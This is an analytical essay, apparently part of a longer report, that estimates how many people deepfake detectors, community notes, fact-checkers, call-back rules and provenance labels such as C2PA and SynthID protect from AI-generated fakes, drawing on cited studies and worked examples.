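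These results could understate or overstate how well fakes can be detected. The researchers ran the general-purpose models with step-by-step reasoning switched off or set low, and the models might do better with other settings. On the other hand, the collection contains only fakes that somebody had already documented, and the models may have seen some of them before. The test also left out watermark readers.

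Tests of tools for the public show a similar pattern. New York Times reporters ran more than 1,000 scans on over a dozen detectors and chatbots in early 2026 for *These tools say they can spot AI fakes. Do they really work?* Many detected a simple AI picture of two people laughing, although ChatGPT failed to recognise it moments after making it. The tools did worse on an invented seaside port, and most failed to flag a picture of an arrested woman that the White House had altered. They did better on genuine images and on audio. An audio detector also averaged above 93 per cent accuracy in an online listening game described in *Eroding Trust in Real Speech* (2026).

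At the 60 per cent that Gemini achieved, the example's 20,000 checks would protect 8,400 people instead of 11,200. A perfect detector would protect two thirds more people than Gemini, and more than three times as many as the average visual detector. Step 4 of the argument is therefore weaker than it looked, because the tools aren't yet "fairly accurate" on the images that matter, but checking still has far more room to grow than accuracy does.

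The formula also leaves out the harm done by wrong answers. At 60 per cent detection, 8,000 of the 20,000 people who check the fake get a result suggesting it is genuine. Some of them were suspicious and would otherwise have rejected it. *A Research Agenda* (2019) described this danger. A faker needs only one image that gets past the detector, and viewers may then find it more credible than if there were no detector.

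With 99 per cent detection, only 200 people would get this false reassurance. If people instead checked ten times as often with the 60 per cent tool, the checks would protect 84,000 people and wrongly reassure 80,000. Many of the 80,000 would have believed the fake anyway, which reduces the harm the tool does. But I would not call a campaign a success if it persuaded millions of people to rely on such a tool.

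Reverse image search has a similar weakness. In *From Verification to Amplification*, Lin, Chen and colleagues (2026) ran 95 misleading images that fact-checkers had just debunked through Google's reverse image search, searching for each one seven times over 15 days in August and September 2024. Of the top results containing the same image, 28 per cent debunked the false claim, 37 per cent repeated it and 32 per cent were irrelevant. Among pages with only similar images, 8 per cent debunked the claim and 79 per cent were irrelevant.

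The order of the results helps a little. The first exact match debunked the claim 42 per cent of the time and repeated it 37 per cent, but from the second result onwards repetition was more common. The results were best about seven to ten days after the fact-check. The researchers first searched a day after the fact-check, so people who search on the day a fake spreads probably find even fewer debunkings.

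The audit may understate how useful the search is for a real photograph with a false caption. Lin and colleagues counted a page as relevant only if it dealt with the same issue as the fact-check, so an old news story showing the photograph with its true date would apparently count as irrelevant.

Chatbots are a poor substitute for reading the matches. For CJR's *Why AI Models Are Bad at Verifying Photos* (2025), researchers at Columbia University asked seven chatbots about ten genuine news photographs. Only 14 of 280 answers gave the correct place, date and photographer. The test is more than a year old, and the newest model tested did best, with just over a quarter of its answers fully correct.

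### Whether accuracy brings users

A better detector might also attract more users. If raising detection from 80 to 99 per cent doubled the checking rate to 4 per cent, it would protect 27,720 people in the example, and most of the gain would come from the extra checks. The closest evidence comes from experiments in which people could choose whether to get advice from an AI system.

von Schenk, Klockmann and colleagues (2024), in *Lie detection algorithms disrupt the social dynamics of accusation behavior*, asked people to judge whether a stranger's written statement about weekend plans was true. A correct judgment earned £0.50. Some participants could pay £0.05 for the prediction of a lie detector that was right 67 per cent of the time, while people judging alone did no better than chance. Only about 32 per cent asked for it.

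Buying the prediction and following it was worth roughly 8p on average, so the 5p price left little profit. Participants didn't know how accurate the detector was. How accurate they thought it was in general had no significant link to their willingness to ask for a prediction, but they were more willing if they believed it was better than the average person, or better than they were. People who rated the detector highly also tended to rate themselves highly, which may explain the difference. Participants who expected more false accusations asked less often.

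*Metacognition and Confidence Dynamics in Advice Taking from Generative AI* (2025) reports a similar pattern in planning tasks. People requested AI advice 81 per cent of the time. They requested it more often when they were confident in the AI and less often when they were confident in themselves. In both studies, people's beliefs about the tool predicted their use of it. Neither study tested whether making the tool more accurate would change those beliefs.

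People will use an inaccurate tool if they can't tell that it is inaccurate. In *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026) asked participants about obscure visual details in films, choosing questions that their AI system almost always got wrong. In one experiment, participants requested its advice on an average of 5.27 of six questions. When each correct answer earned $0.10 and each wrong one cost $0.10, they still requested it on 4.53. When no money was at stake, people with access to the AI answered 11 per cent of the questions correctly, compared with 28 per cent for people without it.

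Telling people how accurate a tool is can correct this, but mainly by making them rely less on inaccurate tools. Bhattacharya, Dugar and colleagues (2024), in *The Good, the Bad, and the Ugly*, had people read transcripts of an old television game show and pick the one honest contestant out of three. Participants then saw an AI system's guess and could switch to it. They relied on the system less when told it was right only 20 or 40 per cent of the time, but being told it was right 60 per cent of the time made no difference, apparently because they already expected about that accuracy.

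The result suggests that a detector can lose users if it performs worse than they expect, but may not gain any by meeting their expectations. *I Hear, Therefore I Trust* (2026), a study of synthetic speech, also cites evidence that even small inconsistencies in a tool's answers erode trust. It notes that people tend to disregard a detector they don't trust.

An error can put users off only if they notice it. Zhou, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Effect of AI Performance, Perceived Risk, and Trust on Human Dependence*, point out that people usually can't check a deepfake detector's answer against the truth. But people know whether their own photographs are genuine, so they will notice when a detector wrongly calls one fake. A detector that misses most fakes could therefore keep a good reputation as long as it rarely flags genuine pictures.

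The effort a detection tool requires may matter more than its accuracy. In *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* (2026), 69 people on a university course made forecasts and could see an AI recommendation by typing a code within a few seconds. They obtained it in 51 per cent of rounds when the code had four characters and 25 per cent when it had ten. Much of the fall came from people who tried and ran out of time. Everyone faced the codes in the same order, so boredom or differences between the tasks could explain some of the fall. Twenty of the 69 never obtained the advice.

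The evidence only weakly supports the idea that more accurate detectors would attract many more users. A developer who wants more people to check would probably do better to remove a step from the checking process than to improve accuracy.

### Acting on the result

The assumption that 70 per cent of people act on a correct result is plausible, but the true share seems to depend on whether they asked for the result. When von Schenk and colleagues' detector predicted a lie, 85 per cent of people who had paid for the prediction accepted it, compared with 40 per cent of those who received it without asking. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) describes an aircraft identification task in which about 45 per cent of the public failed to follow correct advice from an algorithm, as did a similar share of cadets at the US military academy.

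In the example, 13,600 people would be protected if 85 per cent acted, compared with 6,400 if 40 per cent did. That difference is much larger than the gain from making the detector perfect.

More checking would help less if it lowered the share of people who act on the results. Suppose a platform raised the checking rate to 20 per cent by showing results to people who hadn't asked, and the share who act fell to 40 per cent. The total would be 64,000, well below 112,000 but still more than four times the total with a perfect detector at the old checking rate.

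Even 64,000 may be too high. Von Schenk and colleagues calculate that their results are consistent with people ignoring the prediction completely if they wouldn't have asked for it. If viewers of fakes did the same, showing them results would protect hardly anyone new. Viewers probably don't ignore results that completely, because doubting a picture is less uncomfortable than calling a stranger a liar, and AI labels reduce belief among people who notice them.

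### When averages mislead

The three rates also vary from one fake to another, and they probably vary together. People check what looks suspicious, and crude fakes are easier for software as well. Suppose the million views are split equally between two fakes, with these invented rates:

| Fake | Checking rate | Detection rate | Viewers protected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crude | 3.5% | 95% | about 11,640 |
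| Convincing | 0.5% | 65% | about 1,140 |

The average rates are still 2 and 80 per cent, and 70 per cent of people still act. The total is somewhat higher, at about 12,800, but 91 per cent of those people saw the crude fake, which many would have rejected anyway. A perfect detector would protect only about 610 more viewers of the convincing fake, which strengthens the original argument.

The formula also counts some people who needed no protection. If half of those who check and act would have dismissed the fake without a tool, the tool actually protects 5,600 people at the starting point.

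### Fakes with few viewers and high stakes

Counting views treats every viewer as equally important, which is badly wrong for fraud, where deceiving one person can be enough. *The Deepfakes We Missed* (Raza, 2026) describes the 2024 case of an employee at the engineering firm Arup who transferred $25 million after a video call in which every other participant was synthetic.

Suppose the employee had been certain to run a check, with the same 80 per cent detection rate and 70 per cent chance of acting on a correct result. The check would have saved $14 million on average. Raising detection to 99 per cent would have saved another $3.3 million. By comparison, if believing the viral fake costs each person $5, protecting 11,200 people saves $56,000.

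An employer can also require staff to check before every large transfer, which it can't do for people scrolling at home. When checking is compulsory, the detector's accuracy becomes one of the main limits on protection. But detectors for live calls are scarce. Raza classified 389 papers on detecting particular kinds of deepfake and found that 71 per cent dealt with videos of public figures and none with live streams. The search covered few papers from security conferences, so it may have missed some.

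The formula hardly applies to fake intimate images, because such an image can humiliate somebody even if every viewer knows it is fake. Raza describes a 2024 case involving more than 500 South Korean schools and thousands of victims. Victims need platforms to find and remove the images, and a detector helps only if it contributes to finding or removing them.

### Whether good detectors deter fakers

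Accurate detectors could protect even people who never check for fakes by discouraging fakers from making them, but there is little evidence that this happens. Raza considers whether detection research prevented the political deepfake disaster that many experts had feared in the 2024 elections, and finds no published record of detection suppressing a fake before it could do such damage.

People also caught the best-known fakes of the period without relying on detectors. Users and journalists identified a video that recreated the dead Indonesian dictator Suharto as fake. Fact-checkers used context to question a recording released before Slovakia's 2023 election. Reporters and law enforcement traced the robocall that imitated Joe Biden's voice in New Hampshire. According to Raza, platforms' transparency reports don't document detectors operating at the scale needed to deter fakes.

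This is limited evidence against deterrence, because a person who decides not to make a fake leaves no record. But the formula gives another reason to doubt deterrence. At the starting point, checks reduce the faker's audience by 1.1 per cent, and a perfect detector would reduce it by 1.4 per cent, which is too small a loss to make many fakers give up.

Punishment might deter fakers more. *Deterrence Effects of Social Media Interventions on Health Misinformation Dissemination* (2026) distinguishes specific deterrence, which discourages people whom a platform has already punished or informed, from general deterrence, which also reaches people who haven't yet spread anything false. Both depend on somebody finding the fake and acting on it. A platform that scans every upload and suspends repeat offenders could plausibly deter some fakers, but a public checking page that few viewers open probably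 won't.

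## Whether a few checkers can protect everyone else

One person can check a picture and attach the result for everyone who sees it later, because whether the picture is fake doesn't depend on who sees it. The multiplication argument depends on every viewer having to run a separate check. A posted check is what economists call a public good, because many people can use it without using it up and nobody can easily be kept from using it. If enough checks are shared this way, it hardly matters that most people never run one.

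The number of people protected by a notice on a fake is:

viewers protected = views × share of views still to come × effect of the notice

The effect is the share of later viewers whose minds the notice changes. Suppose a fake gets 1,000,000 views, and a notice appears after 40 per cent of them and changes the minds of 30 per cent of later viewers. The notice protects 1,000,000 × 0.6 × 0.3 = 180,000 people. Even a perfect detector protected only 14,000 when 2 per cent of viewers checked for themselves.

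Accuracy also matters more when the result is shared. If the checker's detector catches 80 per cent of fakes, the notice protects 144,000 people on average. With a detector that catches 99 per cent, it protects 178,200. That is 34,200 more people, compared with 2,660 more when viewers checked for themselves. An excellent detector can therefore be worth building even if very few people use it, as long as those users can reach everyone else.

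The checker does all the work and gets almost none of the benefit. If believing the fake costs each person $5, the notice saves other people $900,000 in total and the checker $5 at most. Everyone has a reason to wait for someone else to check, so the checks have to come from volunteers or paid checkers.

### How many views are still to come

Community Notes on X is the best-studied volunteer checking system. X displays a note only if contributors who have usually disagreed in their past ratings find it helpful. This makes it hard for one political side to get its own notes displayed, but reaching that agreement takes time.

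Chuai, Pilarski and colleagues (2024), in *Community-based fact-checking reduces the spread of misleading posts on social media*, studied 237,677 English-language posts on which volunteers had written notes. The median displayed note appeared 18.1 hours after the post. By 6.25 hours, posts that received one had, on average, already collected half of the reposts they would get in their first 36 hours.

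*Community notes reduce engagement with and diffusion of false information online* (Slaughter, Peytavin and colleagues, 2025) gives enough detail to estimate the share of views still to come when a note appears. The study tracked 40,078 posts in the spring of 2023, of which 6,757 received a note. It estimated how each of these would have spread without a note by combining posts that had spread in a similar way but whose proposed notes were never approved. Notes reduced later views by 13.5 per cent and total views by 5.5 per cent. Dividing the second figure by the first gives a share of about 41 per cent for the average note, rather than the 60 per cent assumed above. For reposts, the same calculation gives only 25 per cent.

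There is a large difference between early and late notes that the averages don't show. In this table, the share of reposts still to come is calculated from the other two columns.

| Time from post to note | Reposts still to come | Fall in later reposts | Fall in total reposts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 12 hours | about 50% | 49.6% | 24.9% |
| 12 to 23 hours | about 28% | 44.1% | 12.3% |
| 23 to 47 hours | about 11% | 38.8% | 4.3% |
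| More than 47 hours | about 2% | 6.2% | 0.1% |

Notes that took more than two days to appear had almost no effect on reposts. Views after these late notes were 13.6 per cent higher than expected and replies were 27 per cent higher, so the notes may even have revived interest in old posts. Slaughter and colleagues warn that speed may not explain the whole pattern, since posts that get a quick note probably differ from the others.

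### What a notice changes

Both studies found that people share a post much less once it carries a note. Slaughter and colleagues estimated that later reposts fell by 46.1 per cent, and Chuai and colleagues estimated 62.0 per cent. Most of the difference probably comes from the dates of the data. Chuai and colleagues found that notes became more effective over time, and their data run to June 2024. Their estimates for spring 2023 are close to Slaughter and colleagues' figure.

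Notes seem to work better on pictures than on text. Later reposts fell by 50.7 per cent for posts with a single image and by 37.9 per cent for posts with only text. The reductions were among the largest when the note's writer had raised a concern about altered media. Authors also deleted 17.3 per cent of posts with displayed notes, compared with 9.8 per cent of posts whose notes never appeared. Deleting a post protects everyone who would have seen it later, but not people who see a copy elsewhere.

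Other results seem less encouraging. *Can Community Notes Replace Professional Fact-Checkers?* (2025) points out that the same research team reported a reduction of about 61 per cent in one study and no effect on engagement with misinformation in another. Both results could be right, because notes can sharply reduce sharing after they appear but barely change total sharing if most come late and most misleading posts never get one.

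Fewer reposts don't necessarily mean fewer believers, because people may believe a post but be too embarrassed to share it under a correction. Most later viewers still see the fake. According to *Community Moderation and the New Epistemology of Fact Checking on Social Media* (2025), neither X nor Meta automatically reduces the reach of a post that has a note, so the note has to persuade people.

An experiment on fact-checkers' warning labels gives a better idea of the effect on belief. *As Social Media Scales Back Fact-Checking, Can Technologies Fill the Gap?* (Glauser, 2026) describes a study led by Martel, a marketing researcher, in which over 14,000 Americans judged true and false headlines. Labels reduced belief in the false headlines by nearly 28 per cent and sharing of them by about 25 per cent. Even people with little trust in fact-checkers shared over 16 per cent less misinformation.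 The assumed effect of 30 per cent is therefore reasonable for people paying attention, but probably too high for people scrolling quickly.

With 41 per cent of views still to come and an effect of 28 per cent, the notice protects about 115,000 people rather than 180,000. Some of them would have rejected the fake anyway, but the same is true of people who run their own checks. The 20,000 separate checks with the original detector protected 11,200 people, so one timely notice still protects about ten times as many.

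### How many fakes get a notice

The formula covers fakes that receive a notice, but most don't. Chuai and colleagues found that X displayed only 10.1 per cent of proposed notes. Engadget's *Meta asks the Oversight Board to weigh in (a little)* reports an even lower rate at first on Meta's newer system, which had published 6 per cent of its first 15,000 or so notes by September 2025. A low rate isn't bad in itself, because some proposed notes are wrong or unnecessary.

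A more useful measure is the share of posts known to be false that have a note. Mantzarlis (2026), in *Meta says Community Notes is bigger than fact-checking*, calculated this for posts that the American bureau of the news agency AFP had fact-checked since April 2025. Only 20.5 per cent of those on X and 3.0 per cent of those on Instagram had a note. The Instagram posts without one included false claims about children's vaccines and voter fraud. Meta replied that its system is young and labels twice as many posts a day as its American fact-checking programme did. The system could label more posts and still miss most of those AFP checked if volunteers mostly write about other things.

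If fakes with a million views receive notes at the rate Mantzarlis found on X, the average number of people protected per fake falls from 115,000 to about 23,500. At the Instagram rate, it falls to about 3,400. That is fewer than the 11,200 people protected when 2 per cent of viewers run their own checks, but about 30 times the 112 protected at one check per 5,000 views.

The approval rule probably makes coverage worst for divisive claims, because opposing raters have to agree before anyone else sees the note. Angie Holan, who directs the International Fact-Checking Network, told Mantzarlis that she worries about polarising claims getting no notes. Notes can also fail in an emergency. Research by Demos, a British think tank, found that they were largely invisible to users during the UK riots of summer 2024, according to VOX-Pol's *Crowd-Sourced Content Moderation*.

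AI can write more notes, but people still have to rate them. For *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild*, Li and Bakker (2026) built an AI system that published 1,614 notes on X between November 2025 and January 2026, and compared them with 1,332 human notes on the same posts. Politically moderate raters scored the AI notes about ten percentage points higher, yet X displayed 13 per cent of the AI notes and 18 per cent of the human ones.

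The AI notes seem to have done worse because they arrived later. X lets AI writers see a post only after enough users have flagged it, and by then human notes had often already started collecting ratings. The median AI note had 22 ratings, against 51 for a human note, and X's scoring formula penalises notes with few ratings. The AI notes also had little or no advantage on posts about AI-generated content. AI can save the volunteers a lot of research and writing, but X still depends on people to notice suspicious posts and on others to spend time rating the notes.

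Private checks may also be drawing people away from this work. Glauser reports that Community Notes submissions fell substantially around the time X launched its Grok bot in March 2025. Other changes on X could explain the fall. But if people are asking Grok instead of writing notes, they are replacing a check that could reach every later viewer with one that usually reaches a few dozen people.

### One notice for many copies

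A fake rarely stays in one post, and a note on the original doesn't help people who see a copy. X partly solves this by showing a note about an image or video on other posts with matching media. If a copy is posted after the note exists, the note can reach everyone who sees it. With the 30 per cent effect assumed earlier, the same note on a second post with 500,000 views would protect another 150,000 people, with no extra work for the volunteers.

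Arora, Aouidef and Goel (2026), in *Community Notes Across Platforms*, tested whether notes from X could be used on the same written claims on Bluesky, a smaller social network. Of 340 claims that received helpful notes on X in one week of May 2026, at least 140 also appeared on Bluesky. Of the 916 matching Bluesky posts, 48 per cent appeared after the claim had a helpful note on X. For the rest, the note came a median of about half a day after the post.

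The automatic matching system was right about 73 per cent of the time when it decided that a note applied. If a platform copied 1,000 notes with that accuracy, about 270 would appear on posts they didn't fit. *Scaling Human Judgment in Community Notes with LLMs* (2025) warns that such mismatches could significantly undermine trust.

Arora and colleagues left out notes that depended on attached media, which made up 398 of the 864 English-language notes they had at that stage. These should be easier to match, because software can recognise a copied image more reliably than a reworded claim. But the same image can appear with a different caption, so a note saying that a flood photograph dates from 2019 is useful under a post about this week's flood but unnecessary if the post gives the right year. Notes saying that AI made the picture are safer to copy, because that stays true whatever the caption.

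Professional fact-checks can spread in a similar way. *A Browser-based Open Source Assistant for Multimodal Content Verification* (Milner, Foster and colleagues, 2026) describes a free browser plugin that compares an image with a database of fakes that fact-checkers have debunked and warns the user of any match. This saves journalists from repeating one another's work, but it helps only people who open the plugin.

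A platform can apply a fact-checker's rating without waiting for users to ask. Meta's *Code of Conduct on Disinformation* report for the second half of 2025 states that the company bans advertisements containing material that fact-checkers have rated false or altered. Meta also reviews every advertisement before anyone sees it. This screening misses a lot, at least in Britain. Most of the deepfake videos that the consumer group Which? collected for a test in 2026 were advertisements on social media. Meta removed the ones that Which? reported.

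### Professional fact-checkers since 2025

Meta is using volunteers to replace professional fact-checkers, although volunteers were supposed to add to the supply of checks. In January 2025 it announced that it would replace its fact-checking programme in the United States with its own version of Community Notes. Under the old programme, partner organisations rated posts and Meta labelled the false ones.

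The programme has shrunk more slowly outside the United States. The Oversight Board's *Assessing Meta's Plans to Expand Community Notes* cites media reports that Meta renewed its contracts with fact-checkers there for 2026, but with less money. Partners in the European Union were still rating posts in late 2025, while Meta was considering whether to change its approach there.

The Straits Times' *Oversight board asks Meta not to replace fact-checking with Community Notes* (2026) reports that Meta began testing Community Notes in 16 Spanish-speaking Latin American countries in September 2026. Meta called the test a step towards replacing professional fact-checking across the region, but gave no date. The Oversight Board, which Meta funds to review its moderation decisions, objected the next day. The board had earlier advised Meta to leave countries with repressive human rights records out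 of the first expansion unless Meta could show that it protected contributors' privacy, but the test includes Nicaragua and Venezuela.

The board's best argument is that notes often rely on professional fact-checks. A volunteer can link to an AFP article in a few minutes, but tracing a video to its source may take a day. If Meta's money helped pay for that work, ending the programme could leave volunteers with less to link to, and the notes might become slower or worse. AFP, which supplied the newspaper's report, is one of Meta's paid partners and has an interest in the outcome, but that doesn't make the argument wrong.

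### People who check as part of their job

A newsroom can check a picture before any of its audience sees it. An editor can also require the check for every picture from an unknown source, so it needn't depend on anyone becoming suspicious. A convincing fake then gets the same scrutiny as a crude one, which almost never happens when viewers choose what to check.

*Holding the Line* (Schellmann, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) describes how this works in practice, drawing on a June 2026 workshop that Princeton and New York University researchers held with journalists and technologists. Newsrooms have written sourcing standards, such as the two-source rule, and procedures for publishing corrections. The two-source rule requires a reporter to find a second source for a claim even if the first seems entirely trustworthy.

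These rules can fail when money or time is short. For breaking news, reporters usually check their own work, and dedicated fact-checkers are often junior or freelance staff whom editors can easily overrule. Schellmann and colleagues report what participants said but don't measure how often newsrooms skip a step.

Detectors play only a small part in these procedures. Reporters told the workshop that a 70 per cent confidence score doesn't help them, because they have to decide whether to publish and can't explain to readers where the number came from. Princeton CITP's *Newsroom Guide for Authentication and Verification in the AI Age* (2026) advises newsrooms to use each tool as one part of a longer process that builds confidence, rather than to settle whether something is real or fake.

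The process combines authentication, which establishes where an item came from, with verification, which establishes whether it shows what people claim. Schellmann and colleagues give the example of a photograph of a missile fragment outside a school in Israel. Content Credentials could help show that a camera took the picture, but reporters still had to ask weapons experts whether the fragment came from an Iranian missile.

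Content Credentials have also proved awkward to install. At one news organisation pioneering them, the photo import software deleted the records until staff persuaded the supplier to fix it. Staff can now see the records internally, but the publishing system still removes them before readers see the picture, so readers still have to take the newsroom's word. That may be enough for people who trust the newsroom, and it takes them much less effort than opening a "cr" pin.

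Professionals seem to use checking tools far more than the public. Milner and colleagues, whose plugin has over 140,000 users, surveyed 72 people at a fact-checkers' conference, of whom 19 per cent said they used it very often and 42 per cent often. In CNET's survey, 5 per cent of people said they used a detection tool. But people at such a conference are probably among the keenest users, and several worked for AFP, which helped to build the plugin. The plugin also contains many other tools, including an image magnifier and a metadata reader, so the survey doesn't show how many respondents ran its detectors or read Content Credentials.

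Courts also rely on a written rule rather than individual suspicion. Under Rule 901 of the US Federal Rules of Evidence, whoever offers a photograph or recording must produce enough evidence to support a finding that it is what they claim. This puts the burden on the person who wants others to believe the item, whereas in a feed it falls on the viewer. The rule doesn't require a detector, and testimony from the person who took the photograph may be enough. The bar is fairly low, however, and an authentic recording can still be misleading.

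Banks and election offices can apply the same principle. A bank can require staff to confirm any unusual transfer by calling the customer on a number already in its records. An election office that receives a recording of an official announcing a change of polling place can ask the official. Neither has to work out whether AI made the voice, so the check works equally well against a human impersonator.

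### Private messages and live calls

A scam call has only one listener, and the money may be gone before anyone else hears about it. A notice protects nobody from that call, because there are no later viewers to warn. A warning about the general trick may help future targets, but the next caller will use a different name and voice.

Checkers can protect others a little more easily from fakes in private messages, because people forward them. If somebody posts a fake in a family group of 20 people and a cousin replies that it is false, the reply protects anyone who reads it before believing the fake. But when someone forwards the fake to another group, the correction doesn't go with it. On an encrypted service, the company can't read the messages on its servers, so attaching a notice to every copy is much harder.

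People on a call can't count on spotting a fake. In March 2026, Which? showed 514 UK adults three clips each, drawn from two real videos and two deepfakes. Seventy per cent made at least one mistake, compared with the 87.5 per cent expected from guessing. The published figures imply that people judged about 64 per cent of clips correctly. But they were looking for fakes and weren't under the pressure of a call from what seemed to be a frightened relative.

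Experts with software also struggled. A team at Kingston University ran several detectors on eight deepfakes and conclusively identified only three as fake. Another expert examined three others that the team had classed as real and judged all of them fake. Schellmann and colleagues add that journalists often have no reliable way to confirm that the person on a phone or video call is human.

Three defences avoid the need to judge the voice or face:

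- **Call-back rule.** The person hangs up and rings the relative, bank or colleague on a number they already have. An impostor can control the incoming call but usually can't answer the real person's phone.
- **Family code word.** Relatives agree on a word in advance, preferably face to face, and ask for it whenever a call involves money or an emergency. It works even if the real person's phone is lost, but everyone has to remember the word and keep it secret.
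- **On-device call alert.** Software on the phone listens for signs of a scam, such as a demand for gift cards or for secrecy, and warns the user during the call. The audio can stay on the phone, so the alert needn't expose the conversation to anyone else.

The surveys of how people check media asked about images and news, so they don't show how many families have a code word or how many people call back. The number who have agreed on a rule would in any case overstate the protection, because some will forget it when a caller is crying or claims to be a police officer. The chance of being protected is:

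chance of having a rule × chance of using it × chance that it exposes the caller

Suppose 30 per cent of people have a call-back rule, half of them use it during a real scam, and calling back exposes the impostor 95 per cent of the time. The rule then protects about 14 per cent of the people whom scammers call. A company that requires a call-back before every large payment, and whose staff comply 95 per cent of the time, would stop about 90 per cent of attempts. These rates are invented. The method works equally well in both cases, so the whole difference comes from how often people use it.

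A call alert requires less of people during a scam call, because they don't have to remember a rule or become suspicious first. But if owners have to switch it on, many phones will never give a warning. The person also has to notice the alert while talking and believe it over a voice that sounds like their daughter's.

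## What platforms, phones and browsers show without being asked

A call alert that comes switched on will protect more people than one the owner has to find in the settings. Pictures and videos are similar, except that a file meets four such settings on its way to a viewer, and the viewer controls none of them:

1. The camera or AI generator attaches a provenance record or watermark, or doesn't.
2. The record survives saving, editing and uploading, or disappears.
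3. The platform's software looks for the record when the file arrives, or ignores it.
4. The result appears on the post, behind a tap, or nowhere.

Each step has a default, which is what happens if nobody changes anything. Leaving aside labels that creators add themselves, and platforms that run detectors, a viewer who does nothing sees a label only if the file gets through all four steps:

share of AI items labelled = share signed × share preserved × share read × share displayed

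Each share counts only the items that got through the step before. Suppose generators sign 80 per cent of the AI pictures people post, and 60 per cent of those still have their record on arrival. The platform's software reads 70 per cent of the surviving records, and the platform displays 90 per cent of the records it reads. About 30 per cent of all the AI pictures posted then get a label. If every generator signed everything, the figure would rise only to 38 per cent, because platforms would still lose or ignore many of the records.

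A convincing fake gets a label as often as a crude one from the same generator, as it would in a newsroom that checks every picture. But a forger can avoid the label by choosing a generator that doesn't sign its pictures.

### One picture on three platforms

Suppose somebody asks Google's Gemini for a realistic picture of a flooded high street and posts it on LinkedIn, Pinterest and Instagram without mentioning AI. By default, Gemini attaches a signed C2PA record that marks the picture as made by AI. The person uploads the file straight away, so the record is still in the file when it reaches each platform.

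LinkedIn reads the picture's C2PA record and puts a pin on the picture. Pinterest also looks for C2PA records, but it can interpret only the simpler ones that OpenAI writes, so it shows the flood picture without a label. Instagram seems to ignore C2PA records and look for a plain tag in the file's ordinary metadata. Gemini puts that tag only inside its C2PA record, so Instagram shows no label either. IPTC (2026) worked out these differences from Indicator's March 2026 audit.

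Meta AI's image generator writes the plain tag but no C2PA record, so Pinterest recognises its pictures, Instagram sometimes recognises them, and LinkedIn misses them.

The record can also disappear before the upload. Mantzarlis (2025) reports in *The Indicator Guide to AI labels* that saving an AI video on a laptop and uploading it to a different platform removed the metadata, as did cropping it. If the person had cropped the flood first, LinkedIn would probably have shown nothing. Gemini's SynthID watermark might well have survived the crop, but only a platform that reads SynthID would have found it.

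### What generators and phones sign

The big AI companies mostly sign their pictures, but in different ways. Indicator found in March that Google was adding C2PA records more consistently than it had the previous autumn. Indicator also found that Meta, which sits on the steering committee of the body that writes the standard, didn't seem to be adding any to pictures from its meta.ai site.

IPTC recommends that every generator write both the C2PA record and the plain tag, so that each platform can read at least one of them. This would be an easy fix, and the many images from Gemini might then be labeled on Pinterest and Instagram as well. But anyone can edit a plain tag. Young and colleagues want platforms to explore ways to distinguish secure records from insecure ones. A platform that treated the two alike would label more AI pictures but would also be easier to fool.

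In August 2026, Google began letting users remove the visible watermark from AI-generated pictures, though the invisible SynthID watermark stays (Bonk, 2026, *Google will now allow users to remove visible watermarks from AI content*). Once the visible watermark is removed, viewers have to run a check to find the invisible one.

Google's Pixel 10 phone signs every photograph taken with its built-in camera app. The news site 9to5Google reported in May 2026 that Google was extending this to video on the Pixel 8 and later models. PetaPixel's *Thanks to a Disjointed Rollout, C2PA Content Credentials Look Stuck* reports that in 2025 Samsung's Galaxy S25 by default added a provenance record only to pictures with AI edits.

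PetaPixel, a photography news site, calls Samsung's approach backward because proving that a photograph is real is much easier than proving that one is fake. If every camera signed every photograph, people could distrust any picture without a record, and it would hardly matter whether forgers signed theirs. But until nearly all genuine photographs carry a record, distrusting pictures without one would discredit genuine ones from older phones. Young and colleagues worry in particular about people who record human rights abuses without access to provenance tools.

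Apple took up both approaches in 2026. For AI pictures, it adopted SynthID in iOS 27, as described in TechTrendsKE's *Apple Adopts SynthID to Label AI-Generated Photos in iOS 27* (2026). For genuine photographs, Apple built a camera mode called Reference Image, which is available on the iPhone 18 Pro and Pro Max and is off by default. Gregory (2026), in *Will Apple’s ‘Reference Image’ Feature Help Defend Against AI Manipulation?*, explains how it works:

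1. The photographer switches to the mode before taking the picture.
2. The camera restarts in a strict state, in which the sensor signs the raw pixels before any other software can alter them.
3. The phone adds signed evidence of the earliest and latest time at which the photographer could have taken the picture.
4. The signed bundle, which Apple calls a digital negative, stays on the phone until the photographer chooses to "develop" it.
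5. Apple's servers check the signatures, turn the raw data into a viewable picture and sign the result.

The photographer must therefore make two decisions, at steps 1 and 4, before anyone else can see a signed picture. The first is harder, because people who happen to film a crash or a police shooting rarely know beforehand that they will need proof. Owners can compare the ordinary photograph with the signed version on their own phones, but Apple has only promised that other companies' software will display it.

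Apple (2026) argues that existing systems based on C2PA sign a picture too late, after the phone's software has processed it, so an attacker who controls that software can get a valid signature on a false picture. Apple also objects that such records can tie a photograph to a device or a person, which could endanger people who photograph abuses. All of Apple's developed pictures carry the same signature, so an outsider can't tell whether two came from the same phone.

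Gregory, who runs the human rights organisation Witness and was briefed by Apple before the launch, calls this the most reliable way yet of showing that a photograph depicts reality. But developers quoted in InfoQ's *Apple Reference Image Signs Photos at the Sensor* (2026) pointed out that somebody could photograph a fake on a screen. The sensor would record it accurately, and Apple would sign the photo. Gregory notes that Apple's technical paper doesn't specify whether its fraud checks look for this.

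Reference Image could be very useful to a reporter or a court. It will help people scrolling through a feed much less, because most iPhone photographs will still be unsigned. Apple's signature is also not part of the C2PA standard, so a platform that already reads Content Credentials would probably need extra software to recognise it.

### How many pictures still carry a record

Very few pictures on the web have a C2PA record by the time a reader sees them. IPTC's *C2PA content credentials* (2026) gives results from Metawatch, a program that fetches images from websites and checks their metadata. On 1 July 2026 it found records on 15 of 6,845 images, or 0.22 per cent. Four of the 15 were on IPTC's own site, and without them the share is about 0.16 per cent. The other 11 were on seven news sites in countries including Kazakhstan, Cameroon and Japan.

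OpenAI had signed six of the 15 images, more than anyone else. The other signers were IPTC, Adobe and the design company Canva. No camera maker had signed any. Thirteen of the records were valid. One had an expired certificate, and another was invalid because the image had been changed after signing. IPTC says this typically happens when software compresses images for faster delivery.

IPTC's count covers websites, so it doesn't show how often people upload signed files to Instagram or TikTok. It also doesn't distinguish pictures that never had a record from those that lost one. Both happen, since most cameras still in use don't sign pictures and some newsrooms' publishing systems delete the records. The share was 0.09 per cent in May, but a rise from four images to 15 is too small to call a trend.

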